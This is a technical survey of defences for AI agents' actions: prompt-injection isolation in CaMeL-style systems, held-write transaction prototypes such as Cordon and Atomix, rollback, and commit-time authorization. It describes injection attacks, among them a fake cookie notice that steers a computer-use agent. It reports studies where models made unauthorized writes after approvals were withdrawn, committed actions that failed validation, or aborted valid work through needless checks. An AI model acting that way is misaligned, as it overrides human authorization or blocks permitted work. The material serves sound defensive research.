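1. A planning model sees the user's request, but no untrusted data, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes all the tool calls.
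3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, a second model with no tools extracts it. The interpreter stores the answer as a variable, so the planning model never reads it.
4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the call, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies it.

Plan-then-execute lacks these labels. In the refund case, a policy could require that the order number come from the shop's records of the customer's complaint form. A number the second model extracted from the email would carry the wrong label, and the interpreter would block the refund.

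Such policies also block legitimate work. A rule against paying an account number taken from an untrusted document prevents the agent from paying a bill that arrives as a document. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved its performance on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection.

The fixed plan has its own drawback, which *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) measured without any policies. The paper adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planning model can't see the screen, so it has to write a branch for everything that might appear. The average plan contained 41 tool calls and 40 branches.

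Foerster and colleagues tested this version on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without isolation. The isolated version completed 31 (28%) in one attempt and 62 (57%) in at least one of five attempts. This comparison favors the ordinary agent, which might also have failed some of those tasks on a second try. The comparison with UI-TARS, a smaller model, is fairer. Of the 339 tasks that a program could grade, UI-TARS completed 60 without isolation and 51 with it, in one attempt each. However, the isolated version had help from a separate planning model, and the researchers found that the planner's quality largely determined the results.

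The five-attempt figure is also less useful for tasks that write. It counts a task as a success if any attempt worked, but a failed attempt may already have sent an email or moved money.

An alternative system, Fides, plans one step at a time and hides untrusted results from the planner. In the same experiments, it completed about as many tasks as CaMeL in five attempts. But because Fides sent the whole history back to the planner at every step, it used 29.6 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, compared with 1.88 times for CaMeL.

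An attacker can still influence an agent that follows a fixed plan, because text or images on the screen can determine which branch of the plan runs. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the fake one and landed on the attacker's website without departing from the plan.

Garby and colleagues found another gap, this one in CaMeL's labels. Suppose a program sets a variable to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if the customer's bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips that change, so CaMeL never labels the variable as depending on the balance. The program can then send an email because the variable is still "yes", and the email reveals that the balance is high, which the policy was meant to keep secret. Their system closes such gaps with machine-checked proofs.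 On the banking tasks, it performed about as well as CaMeL without policy checks, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

Multi-agent systems need the same tracking wherever one agent hands work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL's interpreter to keep the labels intact and stop untrusted data from reaching the next agent as an instruction.

### Well-formed proposals that are wrong

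None of these designs catches the original mistake with order 1042, where the agent missed the replacement parcel. The executor pays the $80 because the agent's proposal is well formed, the order is still at version 7, and the amount is within every limit.

A developer could add a rule that rejects refunds while a replacement is on its way. The executor would apply it every time, whereas a model might not always follow the same instruction in a prompt. But somebody has to think of the rule first. Huk calls this the "Garbage Policy In" risk. If the rules let an agent delete a database and the agent submits a valid proposal to do so, the executor will delete it. Limits on single proposals also don't catch harmful patterns, such as an agent that loses the company money by offering every customer the largest permitted discount.

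Free text is even harder to check. GitHub's software can remove suspicious links from a comment, but according to its specification, an agent may still produce plausible content that is inappropriate in context. The separate job does not replace review either. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, some configurations publish content or merge pull requests automatically.

Having a person approve each proposal gives limited protection, because people approve nearly everything. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their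 own projects and had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with its classifier. Still, the decline over a session is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit.

The Stack Overflow article recommends sending people only the exceptions, such as the £15 million property. Anthropic's figures give some support for this. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People may pay more attention to a rare decision that covers a whole task, although a plan also contains more to disagree with.

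Sending reviewers fewer requests won't help if they see only what the agent saw. The agent proposes refunding order 1042 because the carrier hasn't scanned the parcel for nine days. That is true, and a reviewer who reads nothing else will probably approve the refund. The executor should therefore fetch the full shipping history from the database and show it next to the proposal. Once the executor can fetch that history, a developer can also write the missing rule about replacements, so reviewers no longer have to spot them.

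## Prototype tests of holding writes until the task is checked

An executor that checks proposals one at a time can apply every rule correctly and still let a harmful task through, because the harm may come from the combination of steps. Several research prototypes from 2026 therefore hold an agent's writes until a whole task, or a self-contained part of one, is complete. Software then checks the writes together and either commits or discards them. In their designers' tests, two of these prototypes, Cordon and Atomix, stopped every harmful write they were built to hold. The approach is weaker when a write can't wait, when a developer has put a tool in the wrong category, or when the agent can reach the outside world another way.

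### Steps that are harmless one at a time

Chen and colleagues built Cordon around the example of an agent that investigates an outage:

1. The agent reads application logs, which happen to contain an API key, a string that gives access to a service.
2. It runs commands to summarise the failures.
3. It writes a note on how to fix the problem.
4. It prepares a message for the on-call staff's channel on Slack, a workplace chat service.

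Each step is reasonable, and a supervisor would probably approve all four. But if the key ends up in the summary, everyone in the channel can see it. Separate checks on the log and Slack tools would find only an ordinary read and an ordinary message. A filter that searches outgoing text for keys might catch an exact copy but miss one that a command had encoded.

The same problem arises with local files. In another of their cases, a cleanup command deletes files only inside the folder where the agent has permission to work, so a sandbox allows it. The command is dangerous because it deletes so many files, which becomes clear only when software lists all the deletions together.

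### How Cordon holds a task's writes

Cordon operates at tool dispatch. It groups all the calls in one task into a transaction, the database term for a set of changes that take effect together or not at all.

1. Cordon applies local changes, such as edited or deleted files, to a private copy. The agent's later reads come from this copy, so it can build on its own edits before anyone else can see them.
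2. It puts external actions, such as messages, in an outbox. Each entry records the destination, the content, the agent's authority to send it and an idempotency key.
3. It records which result came from which. In the outage example, the chain runs from the log to the summary to the message.
4. Before the commit, it checks the private copy, the outbox and the chain against a policy. One rule forbids sending anything derived from a secret to an unauthorised destination.
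5. If the check passes, Cordon copies the local changes into the real workspace and releases the messages. If it fails, Cordon discards both. It can also hold a single action until a person approves it.

Checks that look at one call at a time don't include the chain in step 3, which is also the hardest part to get right. Cordon treats a summary as derived from a secret even if the key no longer appears in it. This catches disguised keys, but it can also hold up a harmless summary.

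A crash can interrupt any of these steps. Cordon's response depends on how far the task had got:

- If no command has run, Cordon aborts the task.
- If some commands have run, it asks for a manual review, because it can't tell how far the last one got.
- If it was checking the writes, it checks them again.
- If it had started to commit local changes, it compares the files with a list it saved beforehand. It finishes the commit if they match and rolls back if they don't.
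- If it had already dispatched a message, it doesn't send it again without evidence that the first attempt failed.

### Cordon's test results

Chen and colleagues ran 45 risky workflows in areas such as coding, customer support and office work. An unprotected agent committed the harmful write in all 45, and Cordon stopped all 45 before the commit. Adapters modelled on existing defences, such as prompt-level guards, sandboxes and output filters, stopped 14, missed 26 and detected five only after the commit.

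This comparison probably overstates Cordon's advantage. The same team built the workflows, the adapters and Cordon, and Cordon's own rules define what counts as a violation. The 45 workflows also pair nine kinds of defence with five kinds of risk, so each defence worked alone and faced only five cases. A company that combined a sandbox, an output filter and approval prompts might well stop more than 14. The result does support the narrower claim that defences that examine one step at a time miss harm spread over several steps.

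Holding writes did not lower agents' scores on ordinary tasks. On subsets of two standard benchmarks, agents scored 90.0% and 100% with Cordon, compared with 87.5% and 100% without it. These scores don't measure how often Cordon would stop a harmless message and ask for approval.

The risky workflows took 25.55 seconds on average without Cordon and 31.35 seconds with it when a reviewer approved everything. Excluding the time spent waiting for approval, tasks ran 24.6% to 27.9% faster with Cordon. Much of this saving comes from stopping harmful tasks early, so it is unlikely to carry over to normal work. Cordon's own operations took between 22% and 23% of the running time, again excluding the waiting, which is a better measure of its overhead.

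Chen and colleagues also tested rollback in 15 trials in which an agent took a bad step and then had to continue from the earlier state. Cordon's rollback took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the task could continue in all 15 trials. Git's restore command left a median of 73 differences from the earlier state because it ignores files that Git doesn't track, and the task could not continue in any trial. Resetting the Git repository and deleting the untracked files worked in 12 of the 15 trials, but failed when the agent had changed file permissions.

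### Writes that can't wait

Cordon holds every external action that it mediates, but some tasks need an action's result before they can continue. *Atomix*, by Mohammadi and colleagues, gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car, and then needs the real booking details to write a confirmation email. Atomix therefore lets some writes happen immediately, depending on how easily it can reverse them.

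| Class | Example | When the agent makes the call | On commit | On abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Hotel reservation | The booking happens at once | The booking stands | Atomix cancels it, perhaps for a fee |
| Bufferable | Change to a local file | Atomix stores the change | Atomix applies it | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible | Confirmation email | Atomix holds the call | The email goes out | Atomix discards it |

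A developer assigns the class in an adapter, a short piece of code that sits between the agent and the tool. The adapter also lists the resources the tool touches and, for reversible actions, specifies how to cancel them.

Before a commit, the program that runs the agent seals the transaction by declaring that it will add no more reads or writes. If another read or write arrives, Atomix aborts the transaction. Without the seal, an agent could add a write after the check had passed.

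### The refund under staging

The table shows how a shop could apply this to order 1042.

| Call | When it takes effect | What the agent gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Read the order | At once | The order record |
| Refund $80 | On commit | "Queued", with no receipt |
| Save a note | On commit | "Staged" |
| Email the customer | On commit | "Queued", with no proof of delivery |

With staging, the $80 is still in the shop's account when the agent rereads the order and finds the replacement. The program can then abort the transaction, so the payment service never receives the request and the customer never learns of the mistake. This is the main benefit of staging for an agent that reverses a decision, and the program needs no rule about replacements to provide it.

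The adapter's response has to show the agent that the email is only queued. If the adapter returned "sent", the agent might tell the customer in a live chat that the money was on its way, and then the transaction might abort. For this reason, Chen and colleagues count the agent's final reply to the user as an external action. The agent should hold that reply until the commit as well, or say only that the shop is processing the request.

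Choosing the class takes judgment. Atomix's designers list transfers as irreversible, which suits a refund. Another developer might call refunds reversible because the shop can charge the card again. Atomix would then pay the $80 immediately, and the agent's second look would come too late to stop the payment.

The commit can still fail partway, because Atomix releases irreversible actions one after another. If the refund succeeds and the mail server then fails permanently, the customer has the money but no explanation. Atomix retries the email a limited number of times, then stops and reports which action went out. Sending the email first would be worse, because if the refund then failed, the customer would have an email about a refund that never happened. Atomix releases actions in the order the agent requested them, so the agent should request the refund first.

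Holding the email also doesn't guarantee that it goes out only once. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) notes that an outbox normally delivers each message at least once, so the mail service still has to honour the idempotency key.

### Waiting for earlier work on the same order

Several agents may work on the same order, so Atomix also controls the sequence of commits. It numbers reads and writes in order, and Mohammadi and colleagues call these numbers epochs. For a transaction T, e(T) is the highest number among its reads and writes. Each resource r, such as an order or a mailbox, has its own counter, frontier(r). The program that runs the agents raises this counter to a number only when every transaction with a lower number that touched the resource has committed or aborted. T can commit only when

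frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T touched.

Suppose the support agent reads order 1042 at number 5, requests the refund at 6 and queues the email at 7, so e(T) = 7. A warehouse agent started work on the same order at number 4 and hasn't finished.

| Resource | Frontier while the warehouse agent works | Frontier after it finishes | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1042 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
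| Payment account | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Customer's mailbox | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The refund has to wait because 4 is less than 7. An agent working on order 1043 wouldn't delay it, since that order has its own counter.

Once the warehouse agent finishes, every frontier is high enough, but the support agent may have read old data. Atomix therefore also compares the version of the order that the support agent read with the current version. If the warehouse agent has just shipped a replacement, the versions differ, so Atomix drops the refund and the email and schedules a retry, in which the support agent reads the updated order.

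In a test with four agents making conflicting changes to the same orders, Atomix allowed no conflicting commits in 100 runs. Locking an order separately for each call allowed about five per run, because another agent could change the order between the read and the write. Locking it for the whole workflow also prevented conflicts but made agents wait 112 milliseconds on average, while Atomix had no such wait.

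The guarantee depends on the program not raising the counters too early. When the researchers deliberately raised one too early, the transactions committed out of order in all 200 trials. The version check works only if changes are made through software that Atomix controls. If the warehouse changes the order through other software, Atomix doesn't register a new version and will release the refund.

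### Atomix's test results

Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery from faults on the retail tasks of the τ-bench benchmark, in which an agent handles customer requests for a simulated shop. They made 30% of tool calls fail, sometimes after the write had happened. They counted a run as a clean success only if the agent finished the task with no duplicate or leftover changes.

Atomix succeeded in 17 of 30 runs with faults (57%), while six of the seven alternatives succeeded in between 0% and 7%. The seventh, checkpoint replay, which restores a saved state and runs the steps again, succeeded in 16 of 30 (53%), and its difference from Atomix was not statistically significant. Without faults, Atomix completed 60% of a smaller set of ten tasks, so the faults lowered its success rate only slightly.

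The very low scores partly reflect the extreme fault rate. If a task takes ten calls, the chance that none of them fails is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so a system that recovers poorly will fail almost every task. The researchers describe the rate as a way to stress the systems, not an estimate of normal conditions. The gap was much smaller on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, where Atomix scored 57% and one of the weak alternatives, which combines locks with a log for undoing changes, scored 48%.

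Atomix did much better than checkpoint replay at stopping emails that should not be sent. The researchers queued 500 emails in transactions that then had to abort, for reasons such as a failed tool, a timeout or outdated data.

| System | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation after the fact | 400 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email tool in the wrong class | 300 |

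The researchers also tested some of these systems, including Atomix, on 500 valid emails. Each system delivered all of them, so Atomix didn't reach zero by blocking everything. Its zero largely follows from the design, since a held email can't leave before the commit. The test mainly confirms that the code works. Two other methods also reached zero once developers had written special code for the email tool. One needed about 50 lines per tool and the other about 30, compared with 17 for Atomix.

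The τ-bench runs used GPT-4.1, and other tests used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini. These models are old, and current ones would probably have higher success rates. The email results should change less, because the code that holds an email works the same way whichever model requested it.

Atomix doesn't check whether a write makes sense. In one test, it committed all 22 transactions that broke a rule of the task. When the researchers added a check for those rules just before the commit, it committed none of them. So staging would still pay the refund on order 1042 if the agent never rechecked it and nobody had written a rule about replacements.

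### Undoing a write after it has happened

The older way to handle a task that fails halfway is compensation. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, which divides a long transaction into short ones and pairs each with an action that offsets it. If a later step fails, the system runs the offsetting actions. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, adapt this to agents. Suppose an agent has booked a flight and a hotel when the car booking fails:

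1. RAC has logged every tool call, with its inputs and its result.
2. It retries the car booking if the fault looks temporary, then asks a model for an alternative tool.
3. If both fail, it looks up the tool that cancels each completed booking.
4. It takes the confirmation numbers from the log and cancels the hotel, then the flight.
5. It adds a summary to the agent's conversation, so the agent knows that the bookings no longer exist.

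The steps are undone in reverse order because later ones may depend on earlier ones. Recovery uses the log because an agent chooses its steps as it goes, so a developer can't write recovery code for every possible path in advance.

Agent systems differ in how much they rely on a model to undo actions. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM has a model generate the compensating actions when it builds the workflow, while STRATUS has an undo agent work back through a stack of executed actions. RAC uses ordinary code for the rollback. It gets the tool that cancels each action from the tgools' definitions or from the developer, and uses a model only if neither specifies one.

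RAC has a serious weakness in handling tools whose actions can't be reversed. If it finds no way to compensate for a tool's action, it treats the tool as having no side effects. An email tool has no compensating action, so RAC would proceed as if a sent email had changed nothing. Perera and colleagues call this a simplifying assumption that needs more work. Treating an unknown tool as irreversible would be safer.

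Even successful compensation leaves traces. *Mnemosyne* (2026) records compensation as a new step and never deletes the original. Likewise, a refund that a shop takes back still appears on the customer's bank statement as two payments. Other people may also act before the compensation happens. With Atomix's reversible class, for example, a hotel's last room may be unavailable to another guest until Atomix cancels the booking.

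*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) defines a transaction as a limited series of agent steps that commits only if it meets the task's conditions and preserves every rule that must always hold. Otherwise, the system rolls back or compensates for the transaction's effects so that no invalid effects remain. This definition covers both staging and compensation. No system can guarantee this result for an email that has already been sent, and elsewhere the paper limits the guarantee to recoverable effects. Cordon and Atomix come closer to the definition by holding the email until it is clear whether the transaction will commit.

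Sun and colleagues built an agent on this principle but tested it only on data analysis, where a mistake doesn't send or pay for anything. The agent also relies partly on models to decide whether to commit, including a small one that estimates how well the evidence supports each choice, so it could still commit a mistake if those models are confidently wrong. The most useful result is that the system scored 90.0% on one group of tasks when it kept failed steps out of the agent's workspace and conversation, compared with 78.3% when it left them in.

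An abort should therefore clean up the conversation as well as the database. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that software can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point. But the agent still needs to know why the attempt failed, or it may try the same thing again. Both RAC and the system by Sun and colleagues give the agent feedback on the failure.

### Abandoned plans and private copies

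Private copies are especially useful when an agent tries several plans at once and keeps only one. Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with two to 16 competing plans, each of which sent an email. Systems that protected only the database let every losing plan send its email. With 16 plans, 15 lost each time, so 200 trials produced 3,000 unwanted emails. Atomix sent no emails from losing plans.

For programming work, *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) gives each plan its own copy of the files. The original stays frozen while the plans run. The first plan to succeed, for example by passing the project's tests, commits its changes, and the system invalidates the others. Creating a copy takes less than 350 microseconds, whatever the size of the project, because the system copies a file only when a plan changes it. The copies cover only files and running programs, so the system can't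 undo an email that a plan has sent.

*TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses private copies to save time. A small model guesses the agent's next commands and runs them early. The system keeps a result only if the agent then requests that command and the files the command read haven't changed. It also blocks early commands from sending anything over the network. In 100 coding tasks, agents worked 1.31 times as fast. An audit of 4,010 decisions to keep or discard a result found no results that were wrongly kept.

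These file systems differ in who decides to commit. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes YoloFS, a file system that leaves the decision to the user. YoloFS sits between the agent and the whole disk, so it captures changes from any command, however the agent phrases it. The operating system's kernel blocks any commit request from the agent, which makes this a structural limit. After each command, YoloFS shows the agent which files changed, and the agent can return to an earlier state.

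The study tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command secretly did damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code avoided the damage in one task, by examining the program and asking first. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and undid it in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal, including those made by a deployment script that copied the source code elsewhere and deleted the original. YoloFS still held those changes so the user could reject them, but the study didn't test whether real users would notice them. The projects had at most 41 lines of code, which made unexpected changes easier to spot.

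Staging can't protect a secret once the agent has read it, because nobody can make the agent or an attacker forget it. YoloFS therefore prompts the user before a command opens an unfamiliar file outside the project, and the user can permanently block access to that file.

### Changes that nobody requested

Holding a write also lets software check what the write actually changed, which can reveal hidden writes. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that marks invoice 4711 as paid. A database trigger, a rule that runs automatically after certain changes, then also creates a notification. The notification isn't in the agent's request, so checking the request can't reveal it.

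Their system, EffectMatch, runs the update inside a database transaction and leaves it open. It then compares two lists. A contains the changes that the application approved, and E contains the changes that the database recorded:

A = {invoice 4711: pending → paid}

E = {invoice 4711: pending → paid; new notification for 4711}

Because E differs from A, EffectMatch rolls back both changes. The invoice stays pending, and no notification exists. Neither list may come from the agent, because it could then approve its own mistake.

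Zhang and colleagues tested EffectMatch on 12 business tasks, using 39 combinations of task and fault and running each three times. EffectMatch rejected every faulty result and accepted every correct one. The approach requires someone to state the full expected result in advance, which is easy for a status change but harder for an open-ended task such as tidying up customer records. It also can't inspect the effects of a payment at an outside company before the payment happens.

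EffectMatch refuses to run an operation if it finds a way the operation could make a lasting change that EffectMatch can neither observe nor block. Cordon is less strict. It rejects some unsupported tools but may record others without blocking them, so their writes still happen. Neither covers a write that bypasses the system, like the one at PocketOS.

### Deciding which writes are reversible

All of these systems need correct information about the tools. Mohammadi and colleagues introduced errors into Atomix's adapters and ran 200 trials for each kind of error. When an adapter listed too few of the resources a tool touched, 66 trials ended in conflicting changes. When an adapter gave a tool the wrong class, Atomix failed to hold back 17 irreversible actions. Listing too many resources caused no such harm, so a developer who is unsure is safer listing more.

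Choosing the right class is often difficult. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, call a change fully reversible only if the system saved the earlier state, the agent can restore it without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. They graded 536 tools from 20 MCP servers on a five-level scale. Of the 203 that they didn't grade as plain reads, they graded 115 (57%) as irreversible.

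Those grades are drafts, and people would probably disagree about many of them. Of 481 tools with comparable MCP hints, 118 had hints that implied a different grade. One author reviewed 148 tools with help from an AI, and only 75 of the resulting grades matched the draft. Most of the others were more cautious. Part of the disagreement was about whether to count outsiders who might see a change. How to treat the hotel reservation in Atomix's example depends on the same question.

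Restoring a saved copy can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi describe a case where an agent creates a database table and someone else then adds a row to it. Deleting the table returns the database to its earlier state but also deletes the new row. In their tests with text files, software could merge the two sets of changes if they affected separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits for a person to resolve. Private copies reduce this risk because nobody else can build on the agent's changes before the commit, although others may still edit the original in the meantime.

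## Experiments and proofs on approvals that go stale before the write

An agent often checks a condition before writing, such as whether a supervisor has approved a refund, but the answer may have changed by the time it writes. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use failure. Agents are especially prone to it because they reason between steps and may wait hours for a person to reply.

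Lilienthal and Hong (2025) first studied these failures in agents in *Mind the Gap*, using 66 realistic tasks. They rewrote prompts, monitored data for changes, and fused tools to check and act in one call. Together, these measures only reduced the share of vulnerable runs from 12% to 8%. Later researchers moved the check to the moment of the write, which can prevent these failures completely if the check covers the right facts.

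### An approval withdrawn before the refund

Suppose the shop now requires a supervisor to approve every refund, and the agent proposes refunding $80 on order 1042.

1. At 14:00, the supervisor reads the agent's explanation and approves. The order record is at version 7.
2. At 14:01, the agent reads the approval and starts drafting the customer's email.
3. At 14:02, the supervisor opens the full shipping history, finds yesterday's replacement and withdraws the approval.
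4. At 14:03, the agent requests the refund.

An executor that only compares versions of the order would pay the customer $80 without a current approval. The order is still at version 7 because the colleague recorded the replacement before the agent first read the order, and the withdrawal changed a record in the approval system, not the order.

The agent could read the approval again just before paying, but the supervisor might withdraw it between that check and the payment. To prevent this, the sink has to check the approval and make the write in one atomic operation, meaning that no other change can happen between the two.

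### Five facts from one justification

Santos-Grueiro's *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* first appeared in July 2026, and a later revision added more tests. Under what the paper calls commit-time authorization, a write may go ahead only if at least one complete justification for it holds at the moment of commit. A justification has up to five parts.

| Part | What must be true at the commit | In the refund case |
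|---|---|---|
| Grant | The approval is live and names this exact write | The supervisor hasn't withdrawn it |
| Premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | The order is still at version 7 |
| Dependencies | Any steps that had to come first are complete | The fraud check has finished |
| Binding | The request matches the approved write in full | The order, operation and amount are the same |
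| Eligibility | The agent may still act by this route | Nobody has cancelled the agent's task |

Every policy must require a grant and a binding. The other parts are optional, because some writes don't depend on an earlier step or a particular route.

All the parts must belong to the same justification. Santos-Grueiro shows why with a support ticket. Someone gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for the new version but later withdraws it.

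| | Approval 3 | Approval 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Is it live? | Yes | No |
| Does it match the ticket's current version, 8? | No | Yes |

A careless program might ask whether any approval is live, and find approval 3. It might then ask whether any approval matches version 8, and find approval 4. Both answers are true and current, but nobody has a live approval in place for changing the ticket at version 8. The two rules differ only in their order:

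- Correct: there is one justification for which every part holds.
- Wrong: for every part, there is some justification for which it holds.

Santos-Grueiro's prototype, CommitGate, prevents this mixing by having each service sign its facts together with the identifier of the justification they belong to. In a test with LangChain, CommitGate refused a write that combined two approvals, but applied it once Santos-Grueiro removed the comparison of identifiers. Such mixing has appeared only in cases built for testing, which don't show that the fault is common but do give a reason to write the check carefully.

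The rule also avoids some needless refusals. If two supervisors each approve the refund and one changes their mind, the other's approval is still a complete justification, so the refund goes ahead.

### When another service holds the approval

An atomic check is straightforward if one database holds both the approval and the record to change. In the shop, the approval system and the payment service are separate, and a supervisor can withdraw an approval in one while the other is paying. CommitGate handles this with a reservation:

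1. The approval service checks that the approval is live.
2. It issues a reservation for this exact refund, with an expiry time and a number that the payment service will accept only once.
3. The payment service checks the reservation, marks it as used and makes the write in one atomic step.

This limits the gap but doesn't remove it, because a reservation remains valid after the supervisor withdraws the approval. If a reservation lasts for time τ and each service's clock is within ε of the true time, the write can happen at most

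τ + 2ε

after the approval service issues the reservation. With a 10-second reservation and clocks accurate to a millisecond, that is 10.002 seconds. A shop that needs withdrawals to work instantly must be able to revoke reservations too, or make the two services commit together.

A very short reservation may expire before the agent's software can use it. In one test, 16 workers shared a single client program, and the median delay between receiving a reservation and using it was 342 milliseconds. Almost no writes finished within a 100-millisecond limit. When each worker had its own client program, more than 95% of writes to separate records finished within that limit.

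### Approvals in existing products

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for three agent products. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered, although nothing had changed since the approval. For example, a person approved a command and the product ran it with different arguments, in a different folder or on another machine. In the other five, the approval remained in force after a change to something it depended on, such as a script or a policy.

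In most of these faults, therefore, the approval was still valid but was for a different action. Timing was not the cause, and rechecking the approval's validity just before the write would not have fixed them. The count can't show how common either kind of fault is, because 13 of the 17 advisories concern one product and Santos-Grueiro chose the criteria for including them.

Agent frameworks also vary in how they connect a person's decision to a tool call.

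| Framework | What connects the decision to the call |
|---|---|
| LangChain, default mode | The decision's position in a list |
| LangChain, per-call mode | An identifier for each pause |
| OpenHands, a platform for coding agents | The conversation in which the agent is waiting |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | The call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments |

In the default mode, LangChain requires the decisions in the same order as the calls, so a user whose screen sorts the calls by amount could approve the wrong refund. LangChain recommends the newer per-call mode for new agents and plans to make it the default. OpenHands' *Respond To Confirmation* documents a reply with two fields, a yes or no and a reason. The reply doesn't identify an action, and the software runs every pending action once the user confirms. OpenHands also warns that a program can bypass confirmation by calling a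 tool directly.

Of these, the OpenAI Agents SDK ties an approval most closely to the call it was given for. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* explains that an ordinary approval applies to one call, though a developer can choose `always_approve` to let later calls through. Santos-Grueiro found that a newer version also compares the arguments. This prevents an approved $80 refund from becoming an $800 one, but it doesn't detect that someone has shipped a replacement since the approval, because the arguments stay the same.

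Neither LangChain nor OpenHands rereads the approval policy or outside data when an approved tool runs. LangChain tells developers to reread prices, inventory and policies after a long pause, and to enforce the withdrawal of an approval at commit if it must take effect immediately. This is good advice, but following it is optional, and an agent built without these checks will still appear to work.

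A developer can also create a gap by accident. LangChain lets developers supply a function that decides which calls need review, and runs it again when the agent resumes. If the second run returns that no review is needed, LangChain runs the tool and ignores the reviewer's answer, even a rejection. Suppose the function requires review for refunds above a limit in the shop's settings, and the agent proposes an $80 refund when the limit is $50. If someone raises the limit to $100 before the supervisor rejects the refund, the shop still pays it because the second run uses the new limit.

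### What agents do after losing an approval

Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks that involved writing to services on a test machine. The system prompt told the agent to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the approval's owner withdrew it or changed a fact it depended on. The agent either received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how often each model completed the task with an unauthorized write when the software did not block such writes.

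| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Used the status tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |

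Fable has fewer runs because Anthropic's safety filter for cybersecurity blocked many of the requests. Its figures come from the tasks that got through, which may not be typical.

Some failures in the first column were unavoidable because the agent had no way to learn that its approval was gone. But the agent could have seen 14 of the 36 changes with its ordinary reading tools. In those 14 cases, GPT made an unauthorized write in 8, Sonnet in 9, Qwen in 11 and Gemma in 13. Fable answered 11 of the 14 and made an unauthorized write in 6.

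A notice helped every model, which fits the earlier finding that agents follow instructions best when they have just read them. But the notice has to arrive before the model requests the write. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice, the model had requested the write in the same message as the preparation step, so the notice came too late. The status tool helped only if the model used it. GPT nearly always did, while Sonnet used it in a third of its runs and still completed 22 tasks with unauthorized writes.

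Models also judge poorly when they are told whether an action has passed validation. In a separate test, each model saw the validation result for a pending action and had to commit or abort. Qwen committed 207 of the 215 actions that had failed. GPT committed only four of those, but it also aborted all 54 that had passed, because it called for another check, which the test didn't allow. A developer who relies on the model's caution may therefore lose legitimate work.

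### Unauthorized work that counts as success

A test that checks only the final result can't distinguish authorized from unauthorized work. Santos-Grueiro added an approval to three tasks from τ-bench, the simulated shop used in the Atomix tests, and withdrew it just before the agent's first change. Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet each made the change in all three runs. The benchmark's official scorer gave all 12 runs full credit because it compares only the final database with the expected one. When the models received a notice, they didn't change the database.

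Agents also acted on withdrawn approvals when publishing code. Agents running on OpenHands fixed two old bugs in Requests, a widely used Python library, and then published the fix. They had approval to publish to production and a separate approval for staging. In some runs, the owner withdrew the production approval after the agent had read it. GPT, Fable and Sonnet still published to production in all 12 of these runs in which the release service checked only the state of the code. Their code passed every test, so test results alone would not have revealed the problem.

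### Recovery and delay with the check in place

With commit-time authorization, no model made an unauthorized write in any of these studies. The design guarantees this result, because the sink refuses writes under the same rule the researcher used to label them unauthorized. The more useful results are whether agents can still finish permitted work, what they do after a refusal, and how long the check takes.

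In the service tasks, the check never refused a write whose approval was still valid. Each model had 108 runs in which an approval had changed. In 42 of these, there was still a permitted way to finish, such as updating an old fact, and in the other 66 the only correct response was to stop. Of the 42 runs, GPT found the permitted way in 30, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. Fable found it in all 29 runs that the filter let it answer.

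Recovery was easier when the instructions named an alternative. In the publication tasks, the release instructions told agents to use staging if they lost approval for production. After the release service refused the production write, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to staging in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in one. None of them had checked the status before trying production, so the refusal redirected them. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, even with a valid approval.

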